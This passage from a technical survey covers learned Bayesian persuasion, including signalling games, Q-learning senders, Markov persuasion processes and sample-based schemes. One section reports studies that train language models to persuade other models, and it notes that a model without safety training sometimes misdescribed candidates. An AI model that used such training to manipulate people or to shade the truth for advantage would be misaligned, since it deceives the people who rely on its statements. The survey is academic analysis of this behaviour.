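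The second task, Reaching Goals, takes place on a grid of 3×3 or 5×5 cells and lasts 50 steps. The receiver's goal is to reach a green apple, but it observes only its own position. The sender observes everything on the grid, and its goal is for the receiver to reach a red apple. At every step, both receive a penalty that grows with the receiver's distance from their respective goal apples. Whenever the receiver collects an apple, a new one appears at random. The signal is a location on the grid, so the sender has 9 or 25 possible signals, while the receiver has four possible moves.

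The signalling gradient mattered here, and Lin and colleagues call it essential for communication over many steps. The smooth signal probably helps. An ordinary policy gradient uses only the signal the sender sent, whereas differentiating through the receiver's network also estimates how a slightly different signal would have changed the next move. This advantage grows with the number of signals.

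As theory predicts, the sender's payoff was highest when the receiver saw nothing, lower when the receiver saw its own position, and lowest when it also saw the green apple. These comparisons are all between learned schemes, so they don't show how far the schemes on the grid are from optimal. The letter task has a known optimum, but its linear program has only two variables. Running four seeds on the larger grid took up to a day on two graphics cards.

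### Where the commitment comes from

The sender in a Markov signalling game is not obliged to keep to a scheme. Lin and colleagues instead rely on repeated interaction, from which the receiver learns what the signals mean, and argue that this resembles real interactions more closely.

However, repetition alone did not produce persuasion in the letter task, since both methods without constraints collapsed. At $q=1/2$, the professor's payoff still rises with $q$ if the employer's policy stays fixed, and only the penalty stops the professor from recommending more students. In effect, the penalty serves as a form of commitment, since a professor who was free to change the scheme at any time would have no reason to accept the penalty.

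An experiment by Li and colleagues with their letter-writing language models fits this interpretation. The sender's rate of lying hardly changed when they stopped telling the receiver about the sender's scheme, but removing the obedience penalty had a large effect. Their explanation is that reputation takes the place of commitment.

A receiver who plans ahead can also resist. The employer could refuse to hire anyone until the professor becomes more honest. Under the sender's optimal scheme, the employer loses nothing by refusing, because its payoff is 0 either way. More generally, Lin, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Information Bargaining* (2025) that a receiver can always ignore the signals, leaving both sides with the payoffs they would get without information, so a proposed scheme resembles an ultimatum. In the 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues suggest requiring the constraints to hold by a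 positive margin, which gives the receiver more reason to cooperate.

The signalling gradient also requires the sender's program to differentiate through the receiver's policy, which is possible in a simulation but not with a human employer. Lin and colleagues treat the receiver as a stand-in for training and expect the finished scheme to persuade any rational receiver. However, a new receiver would first have to learn what the signals mean. Probine and colleagues study receivers who infer a scheme from repeated interaction, and their bound on the sender's loss grows with the number of signals. The surplus signals that make training easier may therefore make the finished scheme harder for a receiver to learn.

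### A learning sender and a rational receiver

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the learning receiver with a rational one who knows the sender's current policy and best-responds to it. The sender still fails to learn Bayesian persuasion and instead learns to play *cheap talk*, the game in which the sender has no commitment power (*Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, 2023).

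Their sender uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each combination of state and message. The sender updates one entry after each round, and it usually chooses the message with the highest estimate but occasionally tries others. The receiver cannot tell which messages are trials, so it responds to them as usual. The sender therefore learns each message's payoff at the receiver's current level of trust, but to learn the value of a different scheme, it would have to see how the receiver responds to that scheme. It also updates each state separately, without considering how sending a message in one state changes what that message means in another.

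The professor has the same problem. While the employer trusts recommendations, every trial recommendation of a weak student earns the professor a reward of 1, whatever the value of $q$. This is again the $\tfrac23h$ term, and making the receiver faster or more rational does not add the missing term.

Calvano and colleagues analyse a standard cheap-talk game in which the state $x$ is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number $y$ and gets $-(y-x)^2$. The sender gets $-(y-x-b)^2$, so it wants the receiver to choose a number that is $b$ above the state, where $b$ is the sender's bias. When $b=0$ and there are 21 possible states, they prove that any stable outcome of learning achieves at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication. In 1,000 simulated runs from each starting point, the sender achieved between 98.0 and 99.7 percent, even when it started with meaningless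 messages.

It never reached 100 percent in those runs, because experimentation makes messages slightly unreliable. The receiver responds by choosing numbers closer to the middle, the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate, and messages for extreme states merge. Reducing experimentation very slowly almost always led to full disclosure.

In the game with 21 states, no equilibrium is stable under learning when the bias $b$ exceeds 0.025. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one message for all high states, while in lower states it kept switching to the message of a higher state. The meanings of the messages shifted continually, and the receiver adapted. Both sides earned more on average than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. At these biases, reducing experimentation more slowly eventually hurt the sender.

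The persuasion optimum gives the sender a higher payoff than the best cheap-talk equilibrium. A receiver who best-responds is right on average, so the sender's expected payoff is $-b^2$ minus the average variance that remains in the receiver's belief. A sender who can commit would therefore disclose everything. With $b=0.1$ and a continuous state, the sender gets −0.010 from full disclosure, −0.041 from the best cheap-talk equilibrium and −0.093 from no information. The learned cycles improve on the best cheap-talk equilibrium without any commitment from the sender, but they cannot exceed the full-disclosure payoff.

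Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who learns more slowly than the sender would get less information, and that communication could then collapse entirely. Communication did collapse in Lin and colleagues' letter task without constraints, but that task has different payoffs and both sides were learning.

### Language models as trained senders

The same training methods work when the sender is a language model and its signals are sentences. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, train a small model to argue for controversial claims taken from debate collections. The receiver is another language model, which states its support for the claim on a scale from 1 to 7. The sender's reward is based on the *persuasion gain*, the improvement in its payoff over what the receiver's prior belief would give:

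$$r=v(a,\theta)-\hat v(\mu).$$

The sender is Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion weights, and training uses roughly 2,700 claims. Two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, update its weights. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, stays frozen throughout. Cheng and You then test the sender against this receiver and two others that it never met in training. The average changes in support, with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 for comparison, were:

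| Receiver | Rounds | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training helped against all three receivers, so the sender learned more than the quirks of one model. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than training. Even the untrained sender moved Mistral by more than a point in a single round, while DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by less than a quarter of a point.

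Cheng and You define the optimal persuasion gain as the concave closure of $\hat v$ minus $\hat v$, both evaluated at the prior, but they score their models by raw gains. A rough calculation suggests that some of these gains are larger than a sender could achieve with a Bayesian receiver. Suppose the receiver reports the stance nearest to its expected position on the scale. By Bayes plausibility, no scheme can change the expected position on average, so the sender can gain only from rounding. For example, a receiver at 4.4 reports 4. The sender could split that belief into 3.5 with probability 0.1 and 4.5 with probability 0.9, which the receiver would report as 4 and 5 if it rounds halves up. The average report is then 4.9, a gain of 0.9. The gain under this reporting rule is always less than 1, but every sender in the table, including the untrained one, exceeds that limit against Mistral.

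Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers. They asked 45 people to review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The reviewers judged that the receiver had changed its opinion in a reasonable direction 77 percent of the time in the first round and 85 percent in the third. This supports using Llama as a receiver, but Llama was also the hardest of the three to persuade.

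Another problem is that the receiver's weights stay frozen as the sender improves, although its prompt warns that the sender is strategic. A professor trained against a frozen, trusting employer would learn to recommend everyone, which fails once an employer realises that the recommendations are uninformative. Testing on other frozen receivers does not reveal this weakness.

Deployed models raise the commitment problem again. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that cheap talk is the right benchmark for them, because they usually see the relevant facts before they write and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the sender describe, within the conversation, the types of persuader it might be, such as honest or dishonest, so that the receiver can update its beliefs. This description does not bind the sender.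 With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example conversations instead of rewards, small models became as persuasive as much larger ones.

Li and colleagues' letter-writing task has a known optimum, so its results can be compared more directly with theory. Li and colleagues measure *exploitability*, the amount that the two sides could still gain by switching to their best responses, and it fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of prompt improvement. That is still noticeably far from equilibrium, given that the professor's optimal payoff is 2/3. The models consistently learned to describe strong students accurately, except for a version of Llama without safety training, which did not always do so.

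## Persuasion over many steps: Markov persuasion processes

A recommendation can change the situation later receivers face. When a ride-sharing platform sends a driver to one district, fewer drivers are left for the others, and the next driver needs different advice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) model this in *Sequential Information Design* as a *Markov persuasion process*, in which a sender with long-run aims persuades a stream of receivers who each care only about their immediate payoff.

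The process runs in *episodes* of $H$ steps. At every step there is a public *situation* $s$, such as where the drivers are, and a state $\theta$ that only the sender observes, such as which riders are about to book. (Wu and colleagues call these the state and the outcome.) Each step goes as follows:

1. A new receiver arrives, who knows its own payoffs and the prior over $\theta$.
2. The sender commits to a scheme for the current situation.
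3. The sender observes $\theta$ and recommends an action.
4. The receiver acts, both sides collect their payoffs, and the receiver leaves.
5. Nature draws the next situation $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,\theta,a)$.

In the Markov signalling games of Lin and colleagues, by contrast, the same receiver stays for the whole game, and the signalling gradient needs no model of $P_h$.

### Planning backwards

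If the sender knows the dynamics, it can start at the last step and work back. Let $V_{h+1}(s')$ be the most it can earn from step $h+1$ onwards, with $V_{H+1}=0$. An action at step $h$ is then worth

$$Q_h(s,\theta,a)=v_h(s,\theta,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,\theta,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'),$$

and the sender chooses the persuasive scheme that maximises the average of this value:

$$V_h(s)=\max_{\varphi\text{ persuasive}}\ \sum_\theta\mu_h(\theta)\sum_a\varphi(a\mid s,\theta)\,Q_h(s,\theta,a).$$

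This is the usual persuasion linear program with $Q_h$ in place of the sender's payoff. The obedience constraints contain only the receiver's immediate payoffs, because the receiver leaves before the next step. A problem with ten steps and twenty situations requires solving at most 200 small linear programs.

For a two-step example, suppose the professor writes to one employer about one student this year, and to another employer about three students next year. If the first employer hires a weak student, word gets around and next year's employer doesn't recruit at the university. Otherwise, next year's letters earn the professor 2/3 per student, or 2 in total. This year's values $Q_1$ are therefore:

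| Student | Employer hires | Employer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Weak | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

If the professor recommends strong students with probability $x$ and weak ones with probability $y$, the objective is $2+\tfrac13x-\tfrac23y$, and obedience still requires $y\le x/2$. The best choice is full disclosure ($x=1$, $y=0$), which gives a total payoff of 7/3. A professor who ignored next year would choose $y=1/2$ and get 2. If there were one student next year instead of three, the future would be worth 2/3, which is less than the payoff of 1 from placing a weak student now, so $y=1/2$ would be optimal again.

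Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* that the problem can also be solved in polynomial time when the process never ends and the sender discounts later payoffs.

### Optimistic about payoffs, pessimistic about obedience

Wu and colleagues then let the sender learn over $T$ episodes. It knows the receivers' payoffs, as a platform that sets its drivers' pay might, but not the prior, its own payoffs or the transition probabilities. Their algorithm, OP4, does the following in episode $t$:

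1. It estimates the prior by counting past states, and forms a confidence region whose width shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt t$.
2. It estimates $Q_h$ from past payoffs and transitions, and adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is how often it has seen that combination of situation, state and action.
3. In each situation, it considers only schemes that are persuasive under every prior in the region, and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

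There is always such a scheme, since full disclosure is persuasive under any prior.

The pessimism in step 3 protects the sender from the drop at the decision boundary. In the one-year letter problem, if a student is strong with probability $p$, the professor can recommend at most a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of the weak students, so if the professor overestimates $p$ even slightly, the employer stops following the recommendations. If $p$ is really 1/3 and the confidence region runs from 0.30 to 0.36, OP4 uses 0.30 and recommends 43 percent of the weak students, for a payoff of 0.62 instead of the optimal 0.67. The same precaution works for one-shot schemes built from samples, but it matters more over many steps because a disobedient receiver can also move the process into a situation that the sender wanted to avoid.

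The bonus in step 2 keeps the professor from permanently abandoning a good scheme after one unlucky outcome. Suppose that in the two-year example the true probability that a weak hire ends recruitment is only 10 percent, so placing a weak student is worth $1+0.9\times2=2.8$ and the professor should go back to $y=1/2$. If recruitment ends after the first weak hire, a professor who relies on the raw average will switch to full disclosure. No more weak students get hired, so the estimate never improves, and the professor loses about 0.27 in every later episode. A large enough bonus leads the professor to try placing weak students again.

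The professor needs to be both pessimistic about the prior and optimistic about payoffs. If the professor were optimistic about the prior, they would plan for 0.36 and the employer would ignore their recommendations. Pessimism about payoffs would keep them from ever testing whether the bad first impression was right.

With high probability, OP4's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2\sqrt T}{p_0D},$$

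apart from logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on the size of the problem. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Wu and colleagues also give a version for very large problems, where the size factor depends on the number of features that describe the problem instead of the number of situations.

The constants $p_0$ and $D$ come from a regularity assumption. For every action, there must be a probability of at least $p_0$ that the state makes it better for the receiver than any other action by at least $D$. The letter example satisfies this with $p_0=1/3$ and $D=1$. It no longer does if the employer can also offer a trial job, which yields 0.6 with a strong student and −0.2 with a weak one. The trial is the best choice when the employer believes the student is strong with probability 0.4, but it is never best once the employer knows the student's quality. No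 positive $p_0$ and $D$ then satisfy the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. The example with the trial job still meets the weaker condition that makes tie-breaking harmless.

### Starting with no knowledge

*Markov Persuasion Processes* (Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) objects that a streaming service, for example, doesn't know how much its users enjoy each film, and that the factor $1/D$ can be exponentially large. In the paper's version, neither the sender nor the receivers know any of the payoffs, priors or transition probabilities.

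They write the whole planning problem as one linear program. Its unknowns $y(s,\theta,a)$ are the probabilities that an episode passes through situation $s$ with state $\theta$ and recommendation $a$. The sender maximises $\sum y(s,\theta,a)\,v(s,\theta,a)$, subject to the obedience constraints

$$\sum_\theta y(s,\theta,a)\big[u(s,\theta,a)-u(s,\theta,a')\big]\ge0,$$

and to constraints that make the probabilities consistent with the prior and the dynamics.

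The sender can no longer use a persuasive scheme in every episode and also make its average regret vanish. OP4 can always fall back on full disclosure, but a sender who doesn't know the receivers' payoffs can't tell which action to recommend even when it knows the state. Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore measure the total *violation*, which is how much receivers lose by following recommendations instead of best-responding. Their algorithm, OPPS, is optimistic about persuasiveness as well as payoffs, so it allows any scheme that might be persuasive given the data so far.

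How well this works depends on the feedback. Under *full feedback*, the sender learns what every action would have yielded in the situations and states that came up, and both regret and violation grow like $\sqrt T$. Under *partial feedback*, the sender sees payoffs only for the actions that receivers took, so OPPS tries in its early episodes to reach each combination of situation, state and action about $T^\alpha$ times. Regret is then of order $T^\alpha$ and violation of order $T^{1-\alpha/2}$, for any $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on both rates at once. Their proof uses two problems in which only one action benefits the sender. That action is good for the receiver in one problem and bad in the other, and the sender can't find out which problem it faces without adding to either regret or violation.

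Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, had found a similar trade-off for a single receiver who plans ahead through a decision tree. Their sender knows all the payoffs but not the probabilities of chance events. They too prove that no algorithm can be persuasive in every round, and they achieve $\sqrt T$ for both sides under full feedback. Under partial feedback, their violation is of order $T^{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha/2)}$, which is the best possible only up to $\alpha=2/3$. OPPS does better beyond that point because it respects the optimistic obedience constraints even while exploring. For a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates give:

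| $\alpha$ | Regret, both methods | Violation, decision tree | Violation, OPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 63,100 | 63,100 | 4,000 |

The constants matter, though. With five situations, two states and two actions, OPPS has 20 combinations to explore, and exploring them at $\alpha=2/3$ takes 200,000 of the million episodes.

Both papers also assume that receivers follow recommendations throughout. Bacchiocchi and colleagues justify this by noting that the average violation tends to zero. In the letter example, however, $q=0.51$ violates obedience by only 0.007 and is credited with a payoff of 0.673, more than the true optimum, even though a best-responding employer would hire nobody. Wu and colleagues' regret bound requires more knowledge, but it describes payoffs the sender would actually receive from such an employer. Turna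 and colleagues extend the approach that allows violations to a sender that faces a series of related processes and carries over what it has learned.

### When the receiver plans ahead

A receiver who stays for later steps may reject a recommendation even when following it is better than doing nothing. Suppose an employer has a single vacancy, and the professor writes about one student this year and another next year. The second letter will be honest, so waiting for it is worth 1/3 to the employer. If the professor recommends 30 percent of weak students this year ($q=0.3$), hiring a recommended student has an expected payoff of only 0.25, so the employer waits. To get a recommended student hired now, the professor has to lower $q$ to 1/4. The chance of filling the vacancy over the two years is then 2/3, compared with 7/9 if the employer ignored next year and the professor could use $q=1/2$.

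In an example from Gan and colleagues, an adviser wants an agent to move through three places and end up at the third. The agent can leave the first place by either of two moves. One earns it 1 and the other −1, and only the adviser knows which. A short-sighted agent follows the advice, moves on to the third place and gives the adviser a payoff of 6. A far-sighted agent keeps returning to the first place for more good advice, and the adviser gets only 4/3. The adviser can prevent this by making the advice worse, for instance by naming the better move 10 percent of the time and a random one otherwise.

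Schemes for different situations now depend on one another, so the sender can't solve a separate linear program for each. Gan and colleagues prove that finding a good *memoryless* scheme, one that uses only the current situation and state, is hard. If $\lambda$ situations have an uncertain state, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction $1/\lambda^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, even with only two possible states, unless P = NP. The proof starts from the same graph problem used to show that public signalling is hard.

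The sender can partly overcome this difficulty with a threat. It first computes the best scheme for a receiver who plans ahead but expects no further advice. This receiver acts like a short-sighted one whose payoff from each action includes a fixed amount for the future, so the backward method works again. The sender then announces that it will stop giving information if the receiver ever disobeys. Gan and colleagues prove that a far-sighted receiver will follow this scheme too. With the threat, the employer gains nothing by refusing this year's recommendation, so the professor can use $q=1/2$ and still write an honest letter next year after a rejection. The threat relies heavily on commitment, because a professor who carries it out also gives up the chance to place the second student.

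The threat was tested on random problems with ten situations, ten states and ten actions. The sender earned almost as much from far-sighted receivers as from short-sighted ones. But in such problems the future is worth about the same after every action, so receivers have little reason to plan ahead.

### Keeping track of promises

In *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) prove that signalling schemes that depend on past events can earn the sender strictly more than memoryless ones. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of decisions whose results depend on the current situation.) Memory helps because the sender must later compensate a receiver who has passed up good opportunities, but can give less to one who had none, even if both are now in the same situation. Schemes with memory are also easier to compute, at least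 approximately.

Storing a recommendation for every possible history would be hopeless. With ten situations, five actions and ten steps, there are about $2\times10^{16}$ histories by the last step. Bernasconi and colleagues replace the history with one number, a *promise* $\iota$, which is a lower bound on the receiver's total payoff from now on. At each step, the scheme recommends an action $a$ and makes a new promise $\iota'(a,s')$ for each possible next situation. The current payoff plus the new promise must on average be at least the old promise. Obedience then becomes a condition on a single step:

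$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_\theta\mu(\theta\mid s)\,\varphi(a\mid s,\iota,\theta)\Big[u(s,\theta,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\theta,a)\,\iota'(a,s')\Big]\\
&\quad\ge\sum_\theta\mu(\theta\mid s)\,\varphi(a\mid s,\iota,\theta)\Big[u(s,\theta,a')+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\theta,a')\,\hat V(s')\Big],
\end{aligned}$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is what the receiver can earn without further advice. The right-hand side contains the same threat as before.

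The algorithm restricts promises to a grid with spacing $\varepsilon/(2H)$ and works backwards. With ten steps, payoffs between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the grid has 2,001 values. The resulting scheme earns at least the optimum if the receiver obeys, but the receiver may be able to gain up to $\varepsilon$ by disobeying.

*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) removes that weakness with a scheme that satisfies obedience exactly and instead gives up at most $\varepsilon$ of the sender's payoff. This is safer with a receiver who reacts to small differences. Working backwards, the algorithm computes which pairs of sender and receiver payoffs are achievable, and approximates each set of pairs with a polygon. Both sides may have private information, as long as everything hidden is revealed at the end of each step. Without that condition, the problem is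 *PSPACE-hard*, which is at least as hard as NP-hard. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the paper's learning algorithm has regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for both sides.

A far-sighted receiver can also try to mislead a sender who is learning about it. In *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025), the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior and infers it from the receiver's choices. To limit manipulation, the sender waits a fixed number of rounds before using what it has observed. A receiver who discounts the future then gains little from a misleading choice, and the sender's regret grows only as $\log^2T$. The usual safety margins can backfire here, because making each recommendation more convincing may lower the receiver's overall payoff from staying in the relationship. Li and Lin therefore use an adjustment that never lowers this payoff.

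### Evaluating a new scheme from old records

Testing schemes on real people can be expensive or dangerous, so a sender may want to use records of an old scheme to estimate how a new one would perform. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding* (Venkatesh, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2025) studies the case where the receiver has a fixed trait, such as risk tolerance, that the sender can't see. Its example is a warehouse safety manager who sends workers messages ranging from "extremely cautious" to "at ease".

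Simple averages of past reactions can mislead. Suppose half of the workers are careful and slow down after 80 percent of warnings, and the other half slow down after 20 percent. If the manager tended to warn workers who had responded before, 80 percent of the recorded warnings may have gone to careful workers. The records would then show a response rate of 68 percent, but if the manager warned everyone, only 50 percent would slow down.

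Venkatesh and colleagues treat the receiver's belief and trait as hidden parts of the situation, and use successive observations as stand-ins for them. If $Y_t$ is what the sender observes at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the scheme it chooses, they compute the matrices

$$W_t=P(Y_t\mid Y_{t-1},u_t)^{-1}\,P(Y_t,y_{t-1}\mid Y_{t-2},u_{t-1})$$

from the records. Multiplying these matrices along each possible sequence of observations, and weighting the sequences by how likely the new policy is to choose the schemes in them, gives the distribution of the sender's payoff. The hidden quantities cancel out.

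The cancellation requires certain matrices to be invertible, and therefore square, including one that links the full hidden situation to the previous observation. In this model, the full situation consists of everything the sender observes plus the receiver's belief and trait. If the belief or the trait can take more than one value, there are more possible situations than observations, so this matrix can't be square. The method would therefore need richer observations of the receiver or a simpler model of what is hidden. The observations also include the whole history, so the matrices grow quickly with the number of rounds. Venkatesh and colleagues list computational tractability among the open problems, and the warehouse example has no numerical test.

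## Designing a scheme from samples

A sender who doesn't know the prior can estimate it from past states, put the estimate into the linear program and use the resulting scheme. In the recommendation letter example, this approach fails about half the time, however large the sample.

### A small error in the prior

Suppose the professor estimates that a student is strong with probability $\hat p$. The professor then solves the linear program and, following its solution, recommends every strong student and a fraction $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$ of the weak ones. The true probability is 1/3, and the employer knows it.

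If the estimate is 0.32, the professor recommends 47 percent of weak students and earns 0.647, only 0.02 less than the optimum. If the estimate is 0.35, the professor recommends 54 percent of weak students. A recommended student is then strong with probability 0.48, so the employer never hires and the professor earns nothing.

More data doesn't help, because even a very accurate estimate is too high about half the time. The professor's average payoff is about half of 2/3, no better than under full disclosure, which needs no data. Li and Lin make the general point that even when two priors are very close, the best scheme for one can do arbitrarily badly under the other.

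### Mixing in full disclosure

Mixing in some full disclosure, which is persuasive under any prior, can make the estimated scheme safe at little cost. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* gives the formula

$$\varphi'(a\mid\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,\varphi(a\mid\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[a=a_\theta],$$

where $a_\theta$ is the receiver's best action in state $\theta$. With probability $\alpha$, the sender simply recommends what is best for the receiver.

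If the receiver obeys, the sender's payoff falls by exactly $\alpha$ times the difference between the payoffs of the original scheme and full disclosure. In the letter example with $q=1/2$, mixing lowers $q$ to $(1-\alpha)/2$. The professor loses $\alpha/3$, and the employer's expected gain from hiring a recommended student rises from 0 to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the professor loses 0.033 and the employer's expected gain is 0.053 per recommended student.

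To choose $\alpha$, the professor needs a limit on the estimation error. Suppose they know that the estimate is off by at most 0.02. Mixing in about 9 percent full disclosure then makes the scheme persuasive at every prior in that range:

| Estimate | $q$ without mixing | Payoff | $q$ with mixing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.471 | 0.647 | 0.429 | 0.619 |
| 0.35 | 0.538 | 0 | 0.493 | 0.662 |

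The precaution never costs more than 0.06 here, compared with the 0.67 that the professor could lose without it.

The same mixture protects against a receiver who makes small mistakes. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* considers a receiver who may take any action within $\gamma$ of the best one. Let $p_{\min}$ be the probability of the rarest state and $\Delta$ the smallest margin, across all states, by which the best action beats the alternatives. The sender can then guarantee the usual optimum minus $\gamma/(p_{\min}\Delta)$, and even the most favourable mistakes can raise the sender's payoff above the optimum by at most the same amount. For the professor with $\gamma=0.05$, the bound is 0.15 in either direction, while the true changes are about 0.03.

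### When full disclosure adds no margin

Mixing gives an action a margin only if full disclosure sometimes recommends that action. Suppose again that the employer can offer a trial job, which is the best choice when a student is strong with probability between 1/4 and 2/3. Suppose also that 20 percent of students are strong and that the professor earns 1 for a trial or a hire. The best scheme recommends a trial for every strong student and three quarters of the weak ones, so the employer's posterior after a trial recommendation is exactly 1/4. Full disclosure recommends only hiring or rejecting, so mixing it in makes trial recommendations rarer but leaves that posterior at 1/4.

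The remedy is to move the posterior directly. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, do this in three steps:

1. Replace each posterior $\mu_a$ with $(1-\delta)\mu_a+\delta\eta_a$, where $\eta_a$ is a belief at which action $a$ is best by a clear margin.
2. The new posteriors no longer average to the prior, so reveal the state outright with a small probability to restore the average.
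3. Merge each of these revelations with the recommendation of the receiver's best action in that state.

In the trial example, moving the posterior a tenth of the way from 0.25 to 0.4 raises it to 0.265. The professor then recommends a trial for 69 percent of weak students instead of 75 percent, and the payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.755.

Zu and colleagues also bound the price of this safety. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest possible distance between the estimated and true priors, adding up the errors over all states. Let $r$ be a distance such that every action has some belief $\eta_a$ around which it stays best within $r$. A scheme that is persuasive for every prior within $\varepsilon$ costs the sender at most

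$$\frac{4\,\varepsilon}{p_{\min}^2\,r}.$$

The loss therefore grows only in proportion to the error, but the constant is very conservative. In the letter example, $r=1$ and the bound is $36\varepsilon$, whereas the true loss is about $0.75\varepsilon$.

Zu and colleagues' construction starts from the optimal scheme for the estimated prior. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) extends the construction to any persuasive scheme, and Li and Lin extend it to any direct scheme, even one that isn't initially persuasive.

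Merging the signals in step 3 is harmless when the margin is small, but it can greatly reduce the sender's payoff if the receiver tolerates large losses. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) constructs problems in which any uncertainty about the state lets the receiver choose actions that are bad for the sender. The sender must therefore reveal the exact state, which takes more signals than there are actions, and direct schemes lose at least half of the achievable payoff.

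### Solving the linear program on a sample

When there are too many states to list, estimating the whole prior is impractical. Dughmi and Xu avoid this with an algorithm that computes only the recommendation the sender needs at the moment. It requires a way to draw random states from the prior, and payoffs between −1 and 1. For each state $\theta$ that the sender observes, it does the following:

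1. Draw $K-1$ other states from the prior and put $\theta$ at a random position among them.
2. Treat the resulting $K$ states as the whole problem, each with probability $1/K$, and solve the linear program with slightly relaxed obedience constraints:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\,\tilde\varphi(a\mid\theta_k)\,\big[u(a,\theta_k)-u(a',\theta_k)+\varepsilon\big]\ge0\quad\text{for all } a\ne a'.$$

3. Draw a recommendation from the solution's probabilities for $\theta$, and discard the rest of the solution.

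The sender commits to this procedure instead of a written-out scheme. Dughmi and Xu prove that, if the receiver follows the recommendations, the sender's expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best persuasive scheme's. The receiver can gain at most $\varepsilon$ on average by disobeying any recommendation.

The obedience guarantee holds for any sample size. The observed state comes from the same prior as the other draws, so someone who saw the list of $K$ states would consider each equally likely to be the real one. The small linear program describes that person's situation exactly, so its relaxed constraints hold for every possible list and still hold after averaging over lists.

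The payoff guarantee needs a large sample because the best scheme for the true prior must remain nearly obedient on the sampled states. A small sample contains too few relevant states to check rare recommendations. In the proof, Dughmi and Xu replace every recommendation that occurs with probability below $\varepsilon/(4n)$, where $n$ is the number of actions, with the receiver's best action. This lowers the payoff by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the remaining recommendations are common enough for the scheme to stay nearly obedient on the sample.

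The required sample size is

$$K=\frac{256\,n^2}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{4n}{\varepsilon},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of states. It is still enormous. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 45 million. For the twenty stocks with three types each, it is 6.8 billion, more than the 3.5 billion states in the full problem. With thirty stocks there are 200 trillion states, and a sample of 16 billion is enough. These figures come from a worst-case proof, so smaller samples may work well in practice.

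### Why samples alone cannot guarantee exact obedience

The relaxed constraints matter if the receiver always best responds exactly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a large sample, the program recommends about 61 percent of weak students and computes a payoff of 0.74 for the professor, but an employer who won't accept an expected loss of 0.1 hires nobody.

In this example, the professor can repair the scheme without knowing the prior. Replacing it with full disclosure 18 percent of the time lowers $q$ to 1/2, and the same percentage restores exact obedience whatever the share of strong students. The repair works because every wrong decision lowers the employer's payoff by a full point. Dughmi and Xu prove that when the loss from a mistake can be arbitrarily small, no algorithm with a bounded average number of samples can guarantee both exact obedience and a payoff near the optimum.

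Their proof uses a city that always wants commuters to walk. The commuters' payoffs are as follows, where $\delta$ is a small positive number:

| | Rainy day | Sunny day |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | $1-\delta$ | 1 |
| Drive | 1 | 0 |

If it rains every day, driving is slightly better, so an obedient scheme can never recommend walking and the city gets 0. If a fraction $2\delta/(1+2\delta)$ of days are sunny, a commuter who knows nothing about today's weather prefers to walk, so the city can recommend walking every day and get 1.

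An exactly obedient algorithm has to tell these two climates apart before it can recommend walking on a rainy day. With $\delta=0.001$, about one day in 500 is sunny, and a sample of 500 days contains no sunny days 37 percent of the time. For any sample size, the algorithm cannot reliably tell the climates apart if $\delta$ is small enough. A nearly obedient algorithm avoids this problem because wrongly recommending a walk lowers the commuter's utility by only $\delta$.

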